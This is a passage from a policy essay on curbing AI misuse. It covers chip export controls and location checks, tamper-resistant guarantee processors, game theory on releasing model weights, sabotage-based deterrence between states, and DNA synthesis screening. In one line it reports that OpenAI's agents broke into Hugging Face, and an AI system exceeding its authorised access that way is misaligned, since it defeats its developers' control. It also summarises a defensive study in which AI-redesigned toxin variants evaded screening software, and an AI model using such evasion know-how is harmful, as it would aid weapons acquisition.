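Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia had long played down the problem. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress on 1 December 2026, senior lawmakers from both parties said he now accepted that smuggling was real, according to AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026).

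### Checking where a chip is

Congress has responded with three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Match Act would restrict exports of the machines that make chips, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The annual defence bill text that the House published in December included all three. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relayed a report on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

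The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. The current draft would let the department choose inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or location signals.

Inspections are the simplest of these, but a determined smuggler can prepare for them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the criticism is sound, because a company that knows the date can arrange what the inspectors will find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) concerns an alleged scheme to send Nvidia servers to China. According to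 AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*, prosecutors say the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones they had already shipped, a claim no court has yet tested.

Location signals are harder to fake. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the computer measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

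*d* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres, and so not in China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed one up.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The sponsor's account is the only evidence of this, since Nvidia put nothing in writing.

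Even a perfect location check has limits. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, the lost contact is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't reveal where the chip has gone. And when a chip is where it should be, somebody on another continent may still be using it remotely.

### A processor that enforces rules on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that would also cover how people use a chip. A second, simpler processor, called a guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. Both would be inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out, and could sign statements about them with a secret key.

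A company could combine the statements from thousands of chips to prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or its methods. It could also prove how a model had scored on a safety test, or roughly where its chips were. States might one day rely on such proofs in a treaty.

The device could also enforce rules. It might block very large computations without a current licence, or stop working unless the owner installed an update every three months. The rule most relevant to misuse would keep a model's weights encrypted so that they worked only on approved chips with the safeguards switched on, which would make a stolen copy of the encrypted file useless to the thief.

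If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erases the secret key. The chip could then no longer sign anything, which would reveal the tampering the next time an inspector asked for proof. The device could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses in it.

Someone could instead corrupt the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of finished devices and examining them thoroughly. If inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices and *n* of them are corrupt, the chance of picking at least one corrupt device is

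1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If inspectors examine one device in a thousand at random, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices and a more than 99% chance if there are 5,000, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a state that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of chips, but a poor way to catch someone who wants to extract a model's weights, which Aarne and Petrie say may take only one compromised device.

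Nobody had built the full system when Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025, and they expected the work to take several years. Chips could already encrypt data while working on it and confirm their settings to another machine. The system still needed an enclosure that could withstand a hostile government and a reliable way to verify complicated work spread over a great many chips. Early versions might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras instead.

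Even a finished device, like a filter on a hosted model, could not determine a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues accept that it could not identify whether someone searching for software flaws meant to repair or exploit them.

### Slowing the next model

Training a leading model takes so many chips that a developer without enough of them should fall behind. At the rate used earlier, the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every 0.58 years. As a rough first estimate, a developer with a constant supply of computation equal to 1/*k* of a rival's would therefore reach the same ability 0.58 × log₂(*k*) years later.

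Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which by this formula should put Chinese developers about 20 months behind. But in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind in general ability and about five to seven months behind in hacking. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference, perhaps because they trained on other models' outputs, concentrated their chips on a few projects, or obtained more computing power.

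The same formula gives a generous estimate of what stopping smuggling could achieve. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, its developers would have needed another four months to catch up with only the remaining two-thirds. Under the invented figures used earlier, in which general access to a dangerous capability raises the yearly risk from 0.5% to 5%, a four-month delay prevents 1.5 percentage points of risk, which would be well worth having. But export controls do not slow American developers that publish their weights, and Amazon's open-weight model was only six months behind. Delaying general access by more than six months would also require limits on publication in the United States.

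### Running a model that already exists

Someone who downloads a model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. At one byte each, the 3 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 H100s can run the model with a little memory to spare.

| Use | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
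| Threshold in the US rule on rented chips | 760 |
| Running Kimi K3.1 Pro | 40 |
| Running a model as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier | A single gaming card is enough |

If better enforcement had stopped 99% of the smuggling into China, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents would be a trivial amount for training a leading model, but they could still run about 165 copies of K3.1 Pro. Most attackers would not need smuggled chips, because they could rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. The forty needed to run one copy would be far below the American threshold, which in any case applies only to companies from certain countries.

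The industry's growth widens this difference. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues and every new chip has a location check or a guarantee processor from some date, then 27 months after that date the older chips will provide only about an eighth of the total computing power. That may be good enough to govern the training of the most advanced models, because nobody could easily gather enough old chips to compete. But an attacker needs only a few of the millions of old chips still in use. Aarne and Petrie accept that people with bad intentions would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they think gaming cards could be left out of the system.

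In Toner's terms, chip controls are therefore a frontier measure, while preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability target. The controls can delay when a dangerous model becomes available to download, but they do little to stop a small group from running it after that.

### Misuse that needs many chips

Newer models do more of their computing at run time, so large-scale misuse might need enough chips to attract attention. One long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost at most $1,000 at the prices K3.1 Pro's developer charges. If the full $1,000 paid only for H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, the attempt would use 500 chip-hours, and 40 H100s would finish it in about half a day. Making 10,000 such attempts within a month would take about 6,900 H100s running continuously.

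An overall shortage of chips would not prevent the attack, because 6,900 is less than a thousandth of the number available to rent. A cloud company would notice a new customer who wanted that many, and could ask what they were for. But an attacker could split the work among ten companies, so stopping the attack depends on companies checking their customers and sharing what they learn. The attacker could also take a year instead of a month, and would then need fewer than 600 chips.

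Limits at run time are more useful against projects that need many AI systems for a long time, such as inventing a new kind of weapon or running a secret government programme of mass hacking. They offer little protection against a person who wants advice on making a known pathogen. Even if that person, over several months, used as many tokens as the simulated attack did, 40 chips could handle the whole project in no more than half a day.

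The protection also weakens as models become cheaper to run. If the computation needed for a given task halves every 0.58 years, a campaign that takes 6,900 H100s in late 2026 will fall below the American threshold of 760 about 22 months later. To keep catching it, a government would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each time the rule would cover more ordinary businesses.

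## Agreements and threats between states

Such a threshold, however low, applies only to companies and chips within the government's reach. A terrorist can use whichever capable model has the fewest restrictions, wherever its developer is based. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, so an agreement between them would remove much of that choice, though each would also have a reason to break it.

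### A game about releasing weights

Suppose states A and B each have a developer whose model would help terrorists, and each government decides whether its developer may publish the weights. A state that releases alone gains 4, because foreign businesses and governments come to rely on its models, while its rival loses 2 in customers and influence. If both release, they share the market and gain 1 each. Each state loses 3 to misuse once either has released, and a second release adds no harm because attackers need only one model. These numbers are invented, and the table gives A's total first.

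| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B withholds, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If B releases, A gets −2 by releasing and −5 by withholding. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with −2 each when they could both have had 0 by withholding. A state that withholds alone does worst, because it loses business and its citizens are no safer.

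The result depends on how much harm the two governments expect. If misuse does 10 units of harm to each state instead of 3, a state that releases alone gets −6, so neither wants to release first. But if the other is going to release anyway, a state still prefers to release (−9) than to withhold (−12). Each will therefore withhold if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Governments that take the danger seriously thus need reassurance about each other more than they need the threat of punishment. Uncertainty about how much AI helps attackers makes an agreement harder to reach, because each government can then believe it is in the first version of the game, where the harm is only 3.

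In that first version, penalties can make restraint worthwhile. If other states detect a forbidden release with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, releasing alone is worth 1 − *pF*. An agreement is stable once *pF* exceeds 1. *pF* must exceed 3 for a state to withhold even when its rival releases.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the rival withholds | Penalty needed even if the rival releases |
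|---|---|---|
| 100% | Over 1 | Over 3 |
| 50% | Over 2 | Over 6 |
| 10% | Over 10 | Over 30 |

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download should be easier to detect than most arms control violations, because it happens in public. Blame is harder to establish, since a government could say that a company acted without permission or that thieves took the weights. The two sides would also have to agree on a test for which models are too dangerous to release, and developers could tune a model to pass it. Any penalty would come after the release, which nobody can undo, and the rival imposing it would probably have to hurt its own economy.

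Repeated dealings help somewhat. New models appear every few months, and a state that cheats may permanently lose its rival's cooperation. With the original numbers, a state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. However, the rival retaliates by releasing more dangerous models, which harms the rival too.

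### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat terrorists and rival states as separate problems. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They believe that threats can deter states, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, and that governments therefore have to limit what terrorists can do.

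The three authors propose nonproliferation measures for chips, weights and the models people use. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, inspectors would check where the chips are, and owners would retire old ones under supervision so nobody could quietly resell them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights and research secrets to be secure against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who would publish a model on principle. They do not aim to stop the best state hackers, because doing so could take years and drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They also consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than public release, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. So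 they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Publicly available models would have filters, as well as identity checks for users who need riskier abilities. Governments would run mandatory tests of these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The proposal recommends liability over licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

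Of these measures, the ban on publishing the weights of models with virologist-level skills would do most to change the release game. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, so without verification each side would carry on in secret. The publication ban also avoids this problem, because it lets armed forces keep their models.

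The ban may already be late, though. If negotiators set the limit with a written test like the one on which o3 beat most virologists in early 2025, some models already in circulation might exceed it. Models would reach a limit based on laboratory trials later, but such trials are slow and can be inconclusive. Negotiators would probably have to accept a written test that sometimes restricts a harmless model.

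### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) between rival states, a counterpart to the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. If one state races to build superintelligence, perhaps by letting AI systems do the research without people, it could lose control of the result and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. Either outcome gives the rivals a reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

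A rival's possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to physical attacks on the same sites, and finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

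MAIM has little direct bearing on terrorism. Attacking a data centre cannot remove copies of model weights that have already been published, and a foreign government would not notice somebody retraining a downloaded model on a few rented chips. MAIM is relevant mainly because it might slow the race among states, which would leave more time for other protections.

Whether the threat deters anyone depends on what a state could win and lose. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *L* the loss if rivals wreck the project, and *s* the chance that they succeed. The attempt is worth making if (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *sL*, so deterrence requires

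*s* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

If a state would gain ten times as much from winning as it would lose from a wrecked project, its rivals need more than a 91% chance of stopping the project to deter it. Nuclear deterrence works with much less certainty because an attacker could lose its whole country. If the potential loss is ten times the gain, a chance of about 9% is enough. A state could increase its rival's potential loss by threatening the rival's cities or armed forces instead of its computers, but this would be as dangerous as the nuclear standoff it imitates.

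Rivals might not detect the project in time, because a better training method is much harder to see than a missile launch. The paper responds that states can spy on one another, find undeclared data centres by satellite, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Satellite images cannot show, however, whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or training a successor model. The paper also offers a speculative idea that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, so that no human inspector could take secrets home.

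Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government could also mistake a bug for an attack and retaliate.

Sabotage could escalate, because the victim might mistake an attack on a power plant for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear beforehand how they would escalate, improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use bombs, and build data centres far from cities. These steps would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but they would do less about a government that understands the purpose of an attack and retaliates anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme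 in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

MAIM also assumes that AI projects are large enough to target. If developers learn to train leading models across many ordinary sites, or with far fewer chips, saboteurs will have nothing obvious to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections by AI could help, and also say they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Inspection is their weakest answer, since inspectors have to know where to go. Training also gets cheaper so fast that a project that stands out in 2026 could fit unnoticed into an ordinary data centre a few years later.

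The two parts of the strategy also conflict somewhat. MAIM works only if foreign spies can get into AI companies, while nonproliferation requires those companies to keep criminals out. To satisfy both, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. As AI makes expert hacking easier, there will be fewer weaknesses that only a superpower can exploit.

### The nuclear comparison

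The strategy borrows heavily from the history of nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The treaty has only partly worked. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining it, and North Korea left it and built them too. But nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer states than many people had feared, and apparently to no terrorists.

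Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, credits strict control of materials and technology, rules that made each government responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States acted in its own interest by paying to help its rival Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the same self-interest would lead China to guard its AI chips.

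The regime has had major drawbacks as well. States that gave up nuclear weapons had to open their facilities to foreign inspectors, while the existing nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Governments have also used force to stop suspected programmes. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if one nuclear power attacked another's data centres.

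Several of the conditions that helped with nuclear weapons are missing for AI:

| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| A bomb needs scarce material | Anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on rented chips |
| Inspectors can measure the material and notice if some is missing | Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a file |
| Few businesses need the material | Almost every industry wants the technology |
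| Governments closely control the whole industry | Private companies build the models, and some give them away |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain without them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers already move large numbers of chips, and other countries can eventually learn to make their own. Controls give the leader some time, and the important question is how it uses that time. The article adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. It recommends building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil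 Aviation Organization.

The critics are right about the missing input, at least for running a finished model. Their point that AI's value grows gradually applies better to rivalry between states than to terrorism. A small group attempting an attack may get little from a model until it can help them past the stage where they would have failed, and a better model may add little after that. AI Frontiers also notes that more physics PhDs can make it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But physicists, unlike models, can't be copied. In aviation, airlines follow international standards because they want to land in other countries, but a developer that gives away a model's weights needs no such permission.

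Zheng agrees with much of the critics' analysis. He thinks limits on quantities or materials cannot contain AI, and that states should not try to deny the technology to others across the board. But he still wants a nonproliferation regime that targets only the most catastrophic uses and extends from the two leading powers to other countries. This seems more realistic than copying the nuclear treaty, though the problem of verifying compliance remains. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, another of Chan's respondents, points out that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint of nuclear plants, and that states have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

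### What governments and companies have promised

Existing efforts vary in who takes part and in what they have agreed to do.

| Effort | Participants | Commitment | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | US and Chinese presidents | Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | American and Chinese experts | None; they discuss proposals | None needed |
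| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | Auditors hired by each company |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November 2026 | G20 members, if they agree | Human intervention, incident reporting and independent checks | Still to be negotiated |

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing is the one most directly concerned with terrorists and criminals. In the resulting essays, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, an exchange of information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency hotline. The hotline would be useful if, for example, a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other. Qi Haotian, responding from the Chinese side, recommends starting with narrow problems and small steps, so that officials can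 build trust through practice.

These ideas come from private experts, and the governments have moved more slowly. According to Zheng, the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing of substance. He describes the agreement in Lima later that year as largely symbolic. The two presidents called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan in 2025.

The White House Accord is more concrete, but it is between a government and companies, not between states. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to it on 29 September 2026. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

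The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, by 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

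None of these deadlines concerns the publication of weights. The commitments came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they are mostly about keeping models from doing things their developers did not intend. Duball reports that Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI, but after a successful biological attack that would be too late. The signatories do not include Amazon, which has published the weights of its Ergo model, or any Chinese developer. The Accord could still help prepare for agreements between states. A government cannot credibly promise other states that its companies will hold back unless someone is checking those companies, and the auditors could do this later.

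Britain's proposal would involve more states. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to agree on a Manchester Compact (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Its main concern is again loss of control. A letter from AISI, dated the day before Burnham made the proposal, warned that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). A duty to report incidents would also help against misuse, since a method that criminals try in one country will probably turn up in another. But G20 declarations have no legal force, so a government that ignored the Compact would risk little more than embarrassment.

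### Where rivals could still agree

The two powers' interests coincide most closely in biology. A contagious disease would spread to both countries whoever released it, and few customers need a model that knows pandemic viruses in detail. Each state therefore has much to lose from misuse and little to gain from releasing such a model. This matches the second version of the game, in which each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Verification would mostly have to reassure each state that the other is holding back, and either side can test a published model itself.

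Agreement on hacking is much less likely. Intelligence agencies in both countries want models that can break into computers, and MAIM would give them another reason to want such models. Models that are good at ordinary programming also tend to be good at hacking, and programming ability is among the most valuable things a developer can sell. Most damage from computer attacks is recoverable, and a government may not mind criminals who attack only its rival. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side can rely on the other's promise unless breaking it is penalized.

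Rivalry could also spoil an agreement about biology. Chan's exchange of information would include examples of what attackers asked and what the models answered. These could reveal weaknesses in a country's best systems and how closely it watches their users. A Chinese official might also wonder why China should help the United States track chips that American law forbids China to buy. Still, the two countries have shared some information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, and a hotline requires neither side to give away much. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

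Rival states share an interest in stopping terrorists and can probably cooperate on it, but only through a narrow agreement, such as a hotline and a promise not to publish models whose biological capabilities exceed an agreed threshold. This forecast is based mainly on incentives and Cold War precedents, since official talks up to 2025 had produced very little.

Such an agreement between two countries would also protect the world for only a limited time. By the estimate used earlier, about two years after a model is built for $100 million, another developer could match it for $10 million, and that developer might be in a country that had not joined the agreement. Other governments would have to join before then. Qi warns that rules focused narrowly on restriction could widen the technological gap and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. The two powers would therefore probably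 need to offer something in return, as the nuclear treaty offered access to civilian nuclear power. They could, for example, offer hospitals and universities cheap and dependable access to hosted models.

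## Controlling the materials and services an attacker needs

No provider can refuse requests or close an account when someone runs a downloaded model in private. But a model produces only information, and making a disease or a nuclear bomb also takes physical things. The person usually has to get these from somebody else, who can ask questions no matter which AI the buyer used. If something essential is scarce enough, the harm can stay rare even when many people know how to cause it.

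Nuclear weapons are the best example. Nobody is known to have built a homemade bomb from the designs that Ted Taylor's remark prompted, because producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which are expensive and hard to hide. Nielsen calls the material "somewhat well controlled" by the nuclear powers. An AI model that could design a better bomb would change little unless it also helped people get the material.

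In the hazard formula used earlier, scarcity lowers *m*, the share of attackers who get the materials they need. If, as before, there are ten attempts a year, every attacker has the AI, and one in ten gets past the defences, the yearly hazard equals *m*.

| Share of attackers who get the materials | Hazard per year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% |
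| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |

A control on materials therefore has to be nearly complete to give lasting safety by itself. Controls on fissile material may come close to that, but biology has no equivalent of plutonium. The nearest thing is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. Drug companies and universities buy it routinely, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the market at almost $6 billion in 2026. Governments can't keep such a product scarce, but they can make sellers check each order. As IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out, a seller can learn from an order both what somebody wants and who wants it.

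### From order to delivery

The customer first sends the sequence. Under American and British guidance, customers should declare any "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch of genetic code linked to disease or toxicity, and explain why they need it.

The provider then checks who the customer is. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes this check as required for every order, not just suspicious ones. For sequences from some regulated organisms, a British provider should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have them.

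Next, software compares the order with a large database. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, it flags the order if the closest match is a known sequence of concern and otherwise clears it. This method can flag harmless genes from a dangerous organism and can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database. The database is also hard to compile, because governments list dangerous organisms and toxins rather than the particular sequences that make them dangerous.

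A person reviews the orders that the software flags. Most of the customers behind them will be honest, for the same reason that most flagged users of an AI model are, and many will be working on vaccines or treatments. The reviewer can ask about the project or contact the biosafety office at the customer's institution.

If the customer's answers are unsatisfactory, the provider refuses the order and should report it. Reporting matters more than refusing, because a customer who is only refused can try another company.

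Providers don't always follow these steps well. In one exercise that Zakaria and colleagues cite, nearly all of the 38 providers tested sent a nonexistent organisation material they should have questioned.

### Testing the software against AI

AI can design new proteins as well as give advice. In 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to wonder whether it could redesign a toxin so that screening software would miss it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the resulting study. The researchers used openly available AI tools to produce thousands of variants of dangerous proteins. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, changing the words in the hope of keeping the meaning. The researchers then ran the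 variants through the screening programs that DNA companies use.

The programs could not detect the variants reliably. Jake Beal, whose company makes one of the programs, tested it on 10,000 versions of a toxin and found that it detected almost none of them, according to The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper. The team told the affected companies before publishing, and the companies updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the updated programs detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

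"Most likely" was a computer's prediction, because nobody in the study made the proteins. The first result therefore shows that the software had a hole, but not that an attacker could have used it to get a working toxin. The study also dealt with individual proteins, whereas killing millions would probably take a whole contagious organism. It tested only software, so it doesn't show how well companies check customers or handle the orders their programs flag.

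*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. The study suggested that the AI tools tested may not be able to make a protein that still works but differs enough to escape the updated software. Wittmann and Wheeler's team gave four updated programs a harder test, based on 5,505 redesigned sequences. Two did well without further changes. Another missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they also warn that the method won't last. Comparing sequences will stop being useful if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

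The software would then have to predict what a protein does. Early versions of such programs exist, but none was ready for daily use in July 2026. AI design tools could also mark their designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A mark could help a DNA company trace a design, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one. Customer checks avoid this weakness, because disguising a protein doesn't make its buyer look more legitimate.

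### Who has to screen

By late 2026 the main jurisdictions had gone very different distances towards making screening compulsory.

| | Status of the rules | Who remains outside them | Machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers without federal research money, and suppliers that serve only them | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs |
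| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Everyone, until the law takes effect | Would have to include screening |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Anyone who chooses not to follow it | The guidance covers them |
| China | No national rules | Everyone, though some large providers screen voluntarily | No national rules |

The American policy is the most detailed. Recipients of federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening programs that NIST has tested. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls this testing a clear improvement on the previous framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can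 lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy doesn't apply to people who don't take federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens is privately funded. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers can avoid the expense of screening, which lets it offer lower prices and faster delivery than competitors that screen.

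Congress could close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to write screening rules, and the House has its own bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter supporting such a law from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. A law would be harder to undo than an executive policy, which the next president can rewrite. But it would not automatically pay for enforcement, and NIST's duties under the present policy depend on whether it gets funding.

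American rules can influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that Americans buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. They also note that BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese providers, already belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen orders.

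Elsewhere, screening coverage is poor. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. The share of DNA that is screened is probably much higher than a tenth, because the figure is for companies rather than orders and some companies may screen without advertising it. Pan and Cheng (2025) explain in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to have effective laws against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists. Many governments have evidently not taken that to include checking DNA orders. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this more to cost and a lack of policy than to opposition, and recommend starting small providers on basic checks with cheap or subsidised tools.

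*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of providers screened, and each of those caught nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who chose a provider at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA. Suppose that 5% of attackers would get all their materials if nobody screened, and that all of them have to order DNA. Screening would then cut that share, and with it the yearly hazard, from 5% to 1.4%. But it would not stop an attacker who knew which providers didn't screen, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which ones are lax. This will be hard to reconcile with the American policy, under which the government will publish a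 list of certified providers.

### Machines that make DNA on the spot

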